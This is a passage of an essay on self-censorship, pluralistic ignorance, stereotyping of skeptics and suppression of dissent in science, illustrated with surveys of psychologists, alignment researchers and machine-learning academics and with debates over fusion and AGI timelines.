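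In the 1970s the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory she called the spiral of silence. She argued that people fear isolation and keep track of which opinions are gaining support. Those who think their side is losing speak less, which makes their side look weaker than it is, and more of its supporters then fall silent. The evidence for the theory is fairly weak. In 1997 Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan pooled 17 surveys and found that people who thought others shared their opinion were only very slightly more willing to express it. But such surveys typically ask about hypothetical conversations with strangers, who, unlike colleagues, have no say in the respondent's next job.

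Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately doubt a view but believe that most of the others accept it. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found something like this among Princeton undergraduates in 1993. On average, students were less comfortable with the drinking on campus than they thought the average student was.

Pluralistic ignorance and fear can each occur without the other. A group could misjudge its own views just by listening to its most talkative members. Lena might know that half the room agrees with her and still keep quiet out of fear, because only the speaker's opinion affects her grant.

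| | What happens | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | Someone withholds a view for fear of the cost | Private views that go unspoken, and a reason for the silence |
| Preference falsification | Someone states a view they do not hold | Different answers in public and in private |
| Spiral of silence | A view that seems to be losing grows quieter, and so seems weaker still | Perceived support and willingness to speak, measured repeatedly |
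| Pluralistic ignorance | Most members misjudge what most members think | Private views set against guesses about colleagues' views |

### Ten private doubters

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how little public behaviour can reveal about private opinion. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's best-known example was a riot, but the model also applies to speaking up.

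Suppose that ten researchers all privately doubt their specialty's timeline, and that each can see how many of the others have said so. Each will speak once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1. Those two prompt the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

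If the one threshold of 1 is raised to 2, the first person still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet the number of people speaking drops from ten to one. A visitor would think doubt was widespread in the first group and limited to one person in the second, although both contain ten doubters with the same opinions.

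The effect depends on whose threshold changes. Raising the threshold of 5 to 6 would leave five people speaking, while raising the threshold of 9 to 10 would silence only the person who holds it. The people who would speak second or third therefore matter most, and they may not be prominent.

Silence is poor evidence that people agree, and in the model, a sudden outburst of doubt is also poor evidence that they have changed their minds. If the researcher whose threshold rose to 2 gets a permanent job and their threshold drops back to 1, nine more people will start to voice doubts they had all along.

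The model shows only what is possible. It assumes that everyone sees everyone else and has equal influence, whereas in a real specialty one prolific scientist may embolden more people than five students would. Thresholds may also reflect something other than fear. Someone may wait for others to speak because their agreement is evidence that the doubt is reasonable, which is closer to deference than to self-censorship. Applying the model to a real specialty would require knowing its members' thresholds, which the members may not know.

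### Surveys of scientists

For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 scholars and drew up a list of ten conclusions that the field treats as taboo. Most concerned race, sex or gender, such as the claim that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology faculty at 133 highly ranked American universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least some of it. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each conclusion was true or false. They also rated how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it in a professional setting, such as a conference.

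Average reluctance to speak ranged from 26 to 50 across the ten conclusions, and some individuals gave the lowest or highest possible answer. For nine of the conclusions, people who thought the conclusion was true were more reluctant (correlations from 0.15 to 0.50). The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, for which people who thought it was false were more reluctant. If people act on this reluctance, conference discussions will make one side of each question look smaller than it is.

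Tenure seemed to make no difference. Average reluctance was 40.0 among professors who probably had tenure and 40.6 among the rest, and the two groups were about equally afraid of the consequences. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because tenure protects professors from being fired but not from the consequences they fear more. Fear of being fired averaged 18 out of 100, compared with 64 for attacks on social media and 55 for ostracism. Their explanation is plausible, though tenured professors may also differ from untenured ones in what they believe and how much reputation they have to lose.

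Few respondents wanted to impose the penalties that many feared. The survey asked about a scholar who offers genetic or evolutionary explanations for unequal outcomes between races or sexes. Support for ostracising that person averaged 15, and support for shaming them on social media averaged 11. Psychologists may therefore be overestimating their colleagues' hostility, which would be a form of pluralistic ignorance. But the survey didn't ask respondents to guess how their colleagues would answer. Clark and colleagues also allow that respondents may be reacting to a small minority who would punish them.

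A small intolerant minority can be enough to make someone self-censor. To use invented numbers, if each of a professor's 30 colleagues has an independent 5% chance of starting a campaign against the professor, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The professor could therefore have good reason to keep quiet even while knowing that nearly everyone in the department is tolerant.

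Scientists sometimes discourage an idea to protect other people. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) defines scientific censorship as action aimed at keeping an idea from an audience for reasons other than low scientific quality. This includes a researcher's decision not to pursue or share their own controversial ideas. Some researchers want to protect their own reputations, but others want to protect vulnerable groups or spare a colleague a backlash. For example, a mentor may warn a student that a topic would damage their career. The warning raises what Granovetter calls the student's threshold, which here is the number of others who must speak up before the student does.

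The paper is a review and research agenda that takes its figures from other people's surveys. In a national survey of American faculty, 91% said they were at least somewhat likely to self-censor in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media, but only 25% said they were very or extremely likely to do so in academic publications. Because both figures describe the same population, self-censorship can look nearly universal or fairly limited depending on which one a writer quotes. In a 2023 survey in New Zealand, 48% of academics said they were not free to raise differing perspectives or argue against their colleagues' consensus. Of these survey questions, this one is closest to the situation of someone who doubts a specialty's timeline.

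There are several reasons to treat these figures with care. A broad question about self-censorship may count people who keep quiet out of discretion rather than fear, for example to protect a vulnerable group. Clark and colleagues also note that non-profits, rather than academics publishing in peer-reviewed journals, have often done this research. Some of the paper's authors worked for one such non-profit, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which campaigns for free speech. Those ties don't make the numbers wrong. People who already feel silenced may also be more willing to answer a survey about self-censorship.

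More recent American surveys mostly record fear of governments. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026) draws on 4,003 responses from researchers in autumn 2025. Its summary, *Monitoring State and Federal Policy Impacts on Research Practices*, reports that 20% had avoided certain research topics because of state laws and policies. The figure was 29% in states with laws against teaching "divisive concepts" or similar legislation. Times Higher Education's *US scholars self-censoring due to fear of being harassed* (2025) describes a poll of 760 political scientists, nearly two thirds of whom were refraining from certain activities and mainly blamed the political environment beyond campus.

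We can learn little about groupthink from these results, since the threat comes from outside the specialty. But Ithaka S+R's question is better than most because it covers what people have done and ties the behaviour to a cause. The psychologists, by contrast, reported how reluctant they would feel in an imagined situation.

### What self-reports can and cannot show

A self-report can show that someone expects a cost. It cannot show that the cost is real, and a reluctant person may speak anyway.

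It is hard to know which way the samples are biased. Only about one in ten of the invited psychologists responded. Respondents resembled the wider population in age, gender, rank and politics, but they may still have been more fearful or more annoyed than their colleagues. Clark and colleagues point out that people who censor themselves may avoid such surveys or answer less candidly, so the results could understate the problem. People with a grievance may be especially keen to respond, which would lead the results to overstate it.

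Anonymity is also hard to guarantee in small specialties. The psychologists removed all demographic details before publishing their data, even though they were drawing on thousands of people. In a specialty of a hundred people, age, sex and type of employer may be enough to identify someone.

A list experiment can better conceal respondents' individual views. Researchers ask half the sample how many of three harmless statements they agree with, and ask the other half the same question with a sensitive fourth statement added. Nobody reveals which statements they accept. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.7, about 30% accept the sensitive statement. But the method needs large samples. With 62 people in each half and a typical standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about 32 percentage points. A researcher could not distinguish a specialty with no hidden doubters from one where most people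 are hidden doubters.

The reasons for self-censorship also vary by subject. A psychologist who discusses race and intelligence may expect moral condemnation, whereas a researcher who disputes a timeline is more likely to worry about seeming naive or insufficiently committed. The surveys of academics make it plausible that some researchers withhold their views on timelines, but they don't show how many do, or whether those researchers expect the technology sooner or later than their colleagues.

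### Alignment researchers and their guesses about one another

One survey compared people's own timelines with their guesses about their colleagues' timelines. In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company that does research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. They rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, first for themselves and then as they thought the community as a whole would answer. One statement was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ.

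According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, most respondents did not expect AGI within five years (by about spring 2029), but they wrongly predicted that other alignment researchers generally did. Taken at face value, this is pluralistic ignorance about a timeline, in which respondents underestimated how many researchers expected AGI later.

But AE Studio compared the guesses with the survey respondents' own answers. It recruited almost all of them through posts on two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. If these volunteers had longer timelines than the field as a whole, their guesses about the field could have been right. About 60% had worked in the area for less than two years, and their impressions of it may have come largely from what others chose to publish.

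The companion survey shows how much the choice of sample can matter. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 people in effective altruism (EA), the philanthropic movement that has supplied much of the AI safety community's money and members. Respondents predicted that the movement would rate AI risk among the most promising causes, but they rated global health and animal welfare higher themselves. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* called this result overstated. Larger surveys had found AI risk almost level with global poverty and well ahead of animal welfare, and support for causes like AI risk was greater among the most engaged members. Respondents who were thinking of those members may have guessed fairly well.

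The five-point scale is another problem, because a researcher who gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving within five years would probably disagree with the statement, as would one who gives it 2%. The researcher at 35% could truthfully say "I don't expect it" and still talk about the possibility constantly, and colleagues might wrongly conclude that they do expect it.

The result also does not show that anyone was afraid. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers expect AGI within five years and, because they think the matter is urgent, write about it three times as often as the other 70. They would produce 90 of every 160 posts, or 56%. Anyone who judged opinion by reading the forum would mistake the minority for a majority, even though no one had censored themselves.

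Respondents were also wrong about some other attitudes. They expected colleagues to see safety research and work on more capable AI as incompatible, but most did not, and they underestimated how hopeful colleagues were about progress. But they predicted very accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising, perhaps because people reveal their opinion of a research direction by working on it but can keep a forecast private for years.

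### Seventeen interviews

McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them for their own views of how events would unfold, without deferring to others. He found more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected, and thought the field was more divided than an outsider might infer. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from its operators', would take over. Two explicitly rejected it. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive work more cheaply than a person. Seven of the experts expected the first such system to resemble the language models of the time, though with improvements, and four expected something quite different.

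These numbers cannot show how common each view was. McLean deliberately chose people with varied opinions, which made some disagreement likely, and he didn't raise every topic with everyone. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, and he approached some people there, but none were available. Everyone he interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the sample excluded the most thorough skeptics.

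The interviews are somewhat weak evidence for self-censorship, because many participants criticised their field under their own names. Adam Gleave said that the AI safety community had quite possibly harmed the world. McLean suggests that such views can surprise people simply because many of the field's ideas have not been written down and exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation. Four interviewees complained of too little independent thought, but they mostly described deference rather than self-censorship. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring."

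### Anonymous critics of effective altruism

In early 2023, about ten members of the effective altruism (EA) movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published a critique of the movement of more than 20,000 words. They said many others agreed with much of the critique but kept quiet to protect their careers, funding and access to EA events. In their view, the movement welcomed technical corrections but resisted criticism of its leaders and basic assumptions. As an example, they cited an essay that had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires, including Sam Bankman-Fried. Its author had used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 amid fraud.

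The ten also said that each had reached most of the criticisms alone before learning in conversation that others shared them. Their account is consistent with the end of pluralistic ignorance, but also with a few unhappy people having found one another, since people tend to confide in those likely to agree. Publishing together anonymously at least solved the problem that Granovetter's model describes, because no individual had to go first.

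Their anonymity is good evidence that they expected to suffer if they used their names, but one commenter doubted that they would have. The commenter thought EA was unusually open to criticism and asked which major critics had suffered serious personal consequences, setting aside one disputed case. As a counterexample, the commenter described co-writing an attack on GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of the movement. The attack argued that most of the money EA had spent was going to the wrong places, and the commenter said the movement had rewarded them for it because people found the arguments good.

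This is a fair challenge, but critics who sign their names are probably those with the least to fear, so their experiences don't show what would have happened to the others. Anonymous critics make claims about their own prospects that nobody can check. The commenter, too, expected speaking up to do them harm. They disputed the critique's claim that diverse groups reason better, and remarked that even raising the counterarguments probably had negative personal consequences.

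## Stereotyping of skeptics

Stereotyping of skeptics means judging an objection by the kind of person who supposedly makes it. A researcher who stays silent about a doubt has usually imagined how colleagues would react, and often fears that they would judge it this way without asking whether it is true. For example, if someone tells a fusion workshop in 2030 that no commercial plant will open before 2070, a listener can ask about the evidence, such as how neutrons damage reactor walls, or dismiss the claim as what people from the gas industry always say.

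Janis listed stereotyping outsiders as a symptom of groupthink. But it can happen without a cohesive group or ill will, and it is not always a mistake.

### Boundary-work

Scientists have professional reasons to treat some people as outsiders. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that philosophers had failed to find a feature that separates science from everything else, yet editors and funders separate the two every day. He used "boundary-work" to mean scientists publicly attributing selected qualities to science so that some rival activity falls outside it. The qualities change with the rival. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and lecturer, presented science as practical and empirical when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and worthwhile for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. Gieryn doesn't think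 Tyndall was dishonest, since science has all of these qualities.

Gieryn's most useful case here is phrenology, whose followers claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on their skull. In early 19th-century Edinburgh, anatomists said that the phrenologist George Combe had a religious and political mission, that his theory was too vague to test, and that he appealed to popular opinion rather than to experts. Combe replied that the experts had already declared their contempt for phrenology and could not judge it fairly, and he compared himself to Galileo. The anatomists won, and Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic. The British Association for the Advancement of Science also would not let him form a phrenological section.

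The anatomists were right about the bumps, so boundary-work can keep out people whose claims are false. But their side raised two kinds of objection. The philosopher William Hamilton checked Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women and found the opposite, which counts against the claim no matter who makes it. The other objection, that Combe had a religious mission, counts only against Combe himself. Anyone who judged phrenology purely by its advocates would also have rejected some ideas of its founder, Franz Joseph Gall, that physiological psychologists later took up.

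In debates about timelines, people are unusually free to choose who counts as an expert, because nobody trains specifically in predicting when a technology will arrive. An engineer can dismiss a forecaster for never having built a reactor, and the forecaster can dismiss the engineer for never having tracked the accuracy of their own predictions.

### How a stereotype can sustain itself

In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), the economist Glenn Loury explained how suspicion of a certain kind of speaker can persist even if everyone reasons correctly. He argued that the people most loyal to a community's values tend to be those who most want to stay in good standing. If the community shuns anyone who says a certain thing, loyal members have more reason than others to avoid saying it. Those who say it anyway are therefore more likely to be disloyal, so listeners are right to suspect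 them, and this suspicion keeps loyal members quiet.

One of Loury's examples is the 1980s campaign for trade sanctions against apartheid South Africa. The white government was the most visible proponent of the view that sanctions would hurt black South Africans. Helen Suzman, who had spent her career fighting apartheid, also thought sanctions would do more harm than good, but according to Loury, American activists did not take her seriously.

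An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Of 100 people who comment on a technology, 20 are hostile critics who want the field to lose its funding and always say "it will take much longer." The other 80 are sincere, and 24 of them (30%) also believe it will take much longer.

| Sincere doubters who speak | Everyone who says "much longer" | Share of those who are hostile | Doubters as a share of sincere speakers |
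|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 44 | 45% | 30% |
| 12 | 32 | 62.5% | 18% |
| 4 | 24 | 83% | 7% |

If all the doubters speak, a listener who hears someone say "much longer" should assign a 45% probability to the speaker being hostile. If half the sincere doubters fall silent, that probability rises to 62.5%, so the stereotype of skeptics as hostile becomes more accurate even though nobody has changed their mind.

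The last row shows where this could end if the doubters tolerate different amounts of suspicion, with their limits spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At 45% suspicion, 45% of them go quiet. That raises suspicion to 60%, which silences more of them, and so on until only four still speak. A different spread of limits would give a different result, and a group with very high limits would hardly be affected.

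In the last row, 83% of the people who voice the doubt are hostile, but only 45% of the people who hold it are, as before. Even a listener who gets these sums right will be much too suspicious of skeptics as a whole if they generalise from the ones they hear. None of these percentages indicates whether the technology will take longer.

Loury's (2026) lecture *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* returns to the subject and distinguishes the fear of being wrong, which scholars get used to, from the fear of being misclassified. He thinks a would-be critic weighs the chance of persuading anyone against the harm of being taken for the wrong sort of person, and that the people most sensitive to this harm drop out first. The views that remain in public are then more extreme than the views people hold. For timelines, this would mean that someone whose forecast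 for a technology is ten years later than their colleagues' keeps quiet, while someone who thinks the technology is a fraud keeps talking.

### Why an honest adviser might lie

In Loury's account, loyal members care about their standing for its own sake. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) showed that honest people can end up hiding the truth even if they care only about being useful.

Suppose a ministry thinks fusion is equally likely to arrive soon or late, and consults an adviser. The adviser has evidence that points the right way with probability $\gamma$, which is more than a half but less than 1. With probability $\lambda$ the adviser is honest and wants exactly what the ministry wants. Otherwise the adviser is biased, perhaps because of a stake in a rival technology, and wants the ministry to believe "late" whatever the evidence. The ministry matches its spending to how likely it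 thinks a late arrival is. It then learns the truth, revises its opinion of the adviser, and consults the same person on a new question.

At the last meeting nobody has a reputation to protect. An honest adviser reports the evidence and a biased one says "late", so a ministry that hears "late" should believe it with probability

$$P(\text{late}\mid\text{adviser says late}) = \frac{1-\lambda+\lambda\gamma}{2-\lambda}$$

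If the evidence is right 80% of the time and the adviser has an 80% chance of being honest, this comes to 70%. If the adviser has only a 50% chance of being honest, it falls to 60%, so an adviser with a better reputation for honesty has more influence.

At the earlier meeting, an honest adviser with evidence for "late" loses reputation by saying so, because biased advisers say "late" more often than honest ones do. In Morris's model this happens even when "late" turns out to be correct, although being correct can reduce the damage. An adviser who expects to have something more important to say next time may therefore say "soon" now. But the ministry can work this out, so it stops learning much from "soon" as well. If the adviser's reputation matters enough, the ministry learns nothing, even though an honest adviser shares all its aims.

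Morris does not conclude that listeners should ignore speakers' motives. Biased advisers also moderate their advice when they have a reputation to protect, and the ministry gradually learns whom to trust. These gains can outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the numbers.

The model also assumes that everyone knows which way the biased people lean. In a specialty that depends on bold promises, listeners might reasonably suspect the people who say "soon", and then an honest researcher with evidence for an early date, rather than a skeptic, would have a reason to hide it. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) even describes circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position to improve their reputation.

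Experiments support the idea that audiences judge the speaker. *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) reports research in which American liberals decided whether to let the researchers post a tweet in their name opposing the movement to defund the police. According to a summary from the research network CEPR, participants had read an article by a criminologist arguing that more officers on the street reduce violent crime, and the researchers never posted the tweets. Participants were more willing to authorise the tweet if it implied that they had read credible evidence beforehand. When it did, other people thought them less prejudiced and punished them less. The same opinion looked less like a sign of bad character once readers could see another reason for holding it.

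The loss of information also seems real. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, found that college students reported different views on sensitive political topics in public and in private. Barbara Orlando of Bocconi University, describing the work, writes that the public statements were 30% to 50% less informative than the private ones. But these experiments concern some of the most heated subjects in American politics. A researcher with an unpopular timeline probably risks looking foolish more than immoral, and nobody has measured how much information is lost because of that fear.

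### Guilt by association

The climate scholar Roger Pielke Jr. accepted that the planet was warming and supported a carbon tax, but he disputed the claim that climate change had already made weather disasters more frequent or severe. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Science Police* recounts how critics called him a "denier". One close colleague wanted to defend him on social media but admitted being afraid of becoming the next target.

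Climate scientists had reason to be suspicious of critics. During the 1990s and 2000s, industry-funded think tanks and hostile politicians constantly attacked their field, so any given critic had a fair chance of being hostile. Pielke stereotyped his opponents too, repeatedly calling climate scientists "activist scientists". But his views were public and detailed enough that nobody had to guess at them from a label. Jonathan Gilligan, an environmental scientist who disagreed with Pielke about many things, assigned his book to students every year.

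The same article describes a problem related to stereotyping but milder, in which people judge a finding by who would welcome it. The ecologist Mark Vellend and colleagues found that local plant diversity had not declined on average, even though species were going extinct worldwide. A reviewer for *Nature* acknowledged that they had explained the difference carefully but worried that journalists would ignore the explanation. *Nature* rejected the paper, but another leading journal soon published it, and the feared public confusion did not occur. One review cannot show how common this is, particularly as journals reject papers for many reasons, but Vellend wondered how many reviewers have the same worry and don't write it down.

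### When discounting a skeptic is reasonable

A listener has much better reason to discount someone's word than someone's argument. A stranger's unsupported claim that fusion will take until 2070 is only as reliable as the stranger's knowledge and honesty. But if the stranger supplies a calculation about reactor walls, an engineer can check it, and the result does not depend on who employs the stranger.

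Checking every objection takes time. The gravitational-wave physicists whom Collins surveyed ignored an unorthodox paper largely because they had hundreds of others to read. A rule such as "skip papers by people who have never worked on detectors" will sometimes exclude a correct objection, but it can still be sensible, provided that nobody later claims the field has considered and answered the objections in the unread papers.

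A speaker's track record is a better guide than their affiliation, but a record on timelines develops very slowly. Five years without a fusion plant gave little evidence about whether Ines's forecast or Tom's was better. Someone who has repeatedly and wrongly predicted arrival within five years has earned some distrust, but a skeptic who has always said "not yet" has been right every year so far only as they would have been about any technology until the year it arrived. The skeptic's record on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether a test reactor will meet its next target, would be more informative.

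In their work on fringe physics, Harry Collins, Andrew Bartlett and Luis Reyes-Galindo argued that policymakers who cannot judge the science can often recognise a fringe by how its members work. Fringe physicists hold conferences and run journals, but on this account they value individual originality so highly that they seldom build on one another's results. In their view, fringe physics lacks Kuhn's "essential tension" between shared commitment and revolution because almost everyone is in revolt.

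This is a reasonable way for a government to decide whom to consult, but it does not show that any particular fringe claim is false. It would also be a poor way to sort skeptics about timelines, because a professor who publishes in the usual journals, builds on colleagues' results and thinks the technology is forty years away passes all of these tests.

### Can dissent do harm?

Some philosophers go further and argue that certain dissent damages science. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner made this case in 2015, mainly about climate skepticism. They thought that bad objections waste researchers' time and can frighten them away from certain topics or from stating their conclusions as firmly as the evidence allows. They proposed that dissent is harmful to knowledge when four conditions hold together:

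1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. It shows little tolerance for risks to producers, such as the cost of needless regulation, and accepts greater risks to the public in exchange.
4. Those two sorts of risk fall largely on different people.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, who developed their view in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), reply that nobody has found criteria that reliably pick out bad dissent. Scientists may reasonably disagree about which standards apply and how to weigh the risks, and sometimes a good dissenter is challenging the standards themselves. De Melo-Martín and Intemann fear that allowing people to target harmful dissent would also discourage useful critics. They think it would be better to address the reasons bad dissent persuades people,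 including public distrust of scientists and the pretence that policy disputes are purely about facts.

Leuschner answered in 2018 that the worry about disqualifying honest dissenters was reasonable, but that someone still has to expose dissent that companies have manufactured. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Publishing documents that show a firm paid for a conclusion gives readers evidence of where the conclusion came from and doesn't silence anyone. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection is much stronger when an unpaid critic is treated as suspect because a paid one once said something similar, as happened to Suzman.

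### Labels in the AI dispute

People in disputes about AI have labeled their opponents since early researchers dismissed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as an outsider. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum compared skepticism about superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) with the doubt that tobacco companies spread about the dangers of smoking. He warned that AI companies could promote such skepticism to avoid regulation. But he judged that the skepticism he had seen was mostly honest intellectual debate, so his paper doesn't support treating a particular skeptic as an industry mouthpiece. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used a harsher label in the title of a 2021 paper, *AI Risk Denialism*.

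Biddle and Leuschner's conditions don't fit most doubts about AI timelines. Wrongly rejecting an early date could have severe consequences, and a company that resists regulation may well push risks onto the public. But there are no established standards for forecasting AGI, so it is hard to show that a skeptic has violated them, and equally hard to show that someone who expects AGI very soon has. An unpaid academic who expects AGI after 2060 also has no obvious producer's interests to protect.

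People who fear advanced AI face labels of their own. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) mentions "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in an increasingly tribal debate. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes another label, "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Critics regard these as overlapping movements behind both the pursuit and the fear of AGI, and some trace all seven to eugenics.

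Other critics call worries about AI catastrophe pseudo-religious, or complain about how effectively the people who hold them recruit college students. Both criticisms reflect a suspicion that AI safety wins converts the way a religion does. An academic who shares this suspicion may decline an invitation to read about AI risk because it seems like an attempt at conversion, much as a safety researcher may stop reading an article at the word "TESCREAL".

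Defenders of AI safety reply that the acronym merges distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The reply is right about the advocates' arguments, whose soundness does not depend on their philosophy, but it does not fully address how much weight their testimony deserves. Critics may fairly say that if a movement mostly attracts people who already expect AGI soon, agreement among its members adds little evidence that they are right.

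The stereotyping also goes the other way. Bristow and colleagues report that people who work on present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, complain that safety researchers have dismissed their concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status. Even calling those harms "near-term" can imply that the people who study them are short-sighted. Baum worried that companies would exploit skepticism, but Bristow and colleagues point out that companies can also benefit from talk of existential risk. A suspicious listener can therefore find a commercial motive behind either position.

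These labels are especially misleading about timelines, because they combine a view about dates with views about danger and policy. Someone can expect AGI in 2060 and think it will probably kill everyone, or expect it in 2028 and look forward to it. Field found that such beliefs cluster, but his map of the clusters linked two answers even if their correlation was as low as 0.25. If half of all people hold each of two beliefs and the correlation between them is 0.25, someone who knows a person's answer to one question will guess the other correctly five times in eight, compared with four in eight by chance.

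### Have the skeptics read the arguments?

Many safety researchers suspect that skeptics don't know the case for concern. To test this, Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he had emailed. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. He defined AGI as AI better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about".

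Respondents also rated how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field's abstract suggests that only 21% had heard of the term, but in the detailed results, 21% knew it at least fairly well and 63% had at most heard of it.

Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. The better they knew instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI (a correlation of −0.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the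 research than from disagreement with its premises.

The correlation is real but small. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and if all 111 people answered both questions, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.40 and −0.05. It could also arise even if reading changed no one's mind, because people who are already worried have more reason to study AI safety, and people who find the first few arguments unconvincing have less reason to continue.

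The presence of safety researchers in the sample could also produce much of the correlation. They know the vocabulary from their work, and few people choose that work if they think the risks are exaggerated. In an invented sample of 100 respondents, 10 are safety researchers, all of whom know the term and none of whom thinks the risks are overstated. Of the other 90, 10 know the term and 80 don't, and half of each group thinks the risks are overstated. Familiarity makes no difference among these 90, but the correlation across all 100 is −0.20. Field's sample had even fewer safety researchers (the averages he reports for them fit a group of seven), but their views differed sharply from everyone else's. A fairer test would look for the correlation among the academics alone.

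People can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. Some had evidently met the idea without its name or worked it out for themselves.

Field's survey included an experiment on whether reading about AI risk makes people more concerned. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then rated the same statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This result does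 not support the idea that reading persuades skeptics, but it is only weak evidence against it, because just 87 people reached this stage and reading an excerpt for five minutes is not the same as studying a literature.

The survey shows that the less worried respondents knew less of the vocabulary of AI safety. It does not show that learning it would change their minds, so a safety researcher who answers a skeptic with "you haven't read the arguments" is guessing. A skeptic could use the same results to guess that safety researchers would change their minds if they learned more about machine learning, because those in the sample knew less about technical concepts such as Markov random fields, a way of representing the dependencies among many uncertain quantities. Each side could define expertise as what it already knows, and most of its opponents would then not count as experts.

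## Pressure on dissenters at conferences and in research forums

People who distrust a skeptic can leave them off a conference programme, reject their paper or complain to their employer. Dissenters often call all of this suppression, even though conferences and journals have to turn some work down and much of that work is bad.

### Suppression, criticism and justified rejection

Suppression of dissent is any action, other than answering the argument, that stops or penalises a dissenter. In *Suppression of Dissent* (2012), the social scientist Brian Martin distinguishes direct from indirect suppression. Direct suppression penalises a particular act that threatens a powerful group, through measures such as dismissal, a blocked appointment or a withdrawn grant. Indirect suppression happens when powerful groups control the institutions that employ and educate people, so that anyone whose ideas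 don't fit gets few chances to pursue them.

Martin gives the example of Melvin Reuber, who headed a laboratory at an American government cancer research centre. His studies linking pesticides to cancer helped get several products banned. In 1981 the centre's director, who had previously given him the highest commendations, sent him a harsh reprimand, and a petrochemical industry newsletter soon printed its substance. Martin regards writing to a journal to explain why a study is weak as ordinary criticism, whereas a complaint to a scientist's boss or funder looks like an attempt to apply pressure. Harsh wording alone does not turn criticism into pressure, although fields differ in how much abuse they tolerate.

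Suppression is hard to tell from justified rejection, because in both cases the people responsible will say the work was poor, and will usually believe it. Martin proposes a double standard test, which compares the dissenter's treatment with that of equally qualified people who did not dissent. If a scientist who warned about a chemical loses a post for weak performance while colleagues with worse records keep theirs, suppression is likely, though Martin accepts that the test can never prove it.

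The test works best for dismissals, which are rare and leave records, and badly for conferences and journals, which constantly reject people and seldom publish their reasons. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, someone with average work has a 24% chance of five rejections in a row. A pattern across many people is more informative. Suppose skeptics submit 40 abstracts that are as good as everyone else's, and the organisers accept four instead of the expected ten. Chance would produce a result that low less than 2% of the time. But someone has to judge whether the abstracts are as good, and the two sides may disagree about that.

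The test can also miss suppression. If journals have unfairly blocked a dissenter's papers for ten years, the dissenter will have few publications, and comparing them with other people who have few publications will make their treatment look fair.

### What a meeting controls

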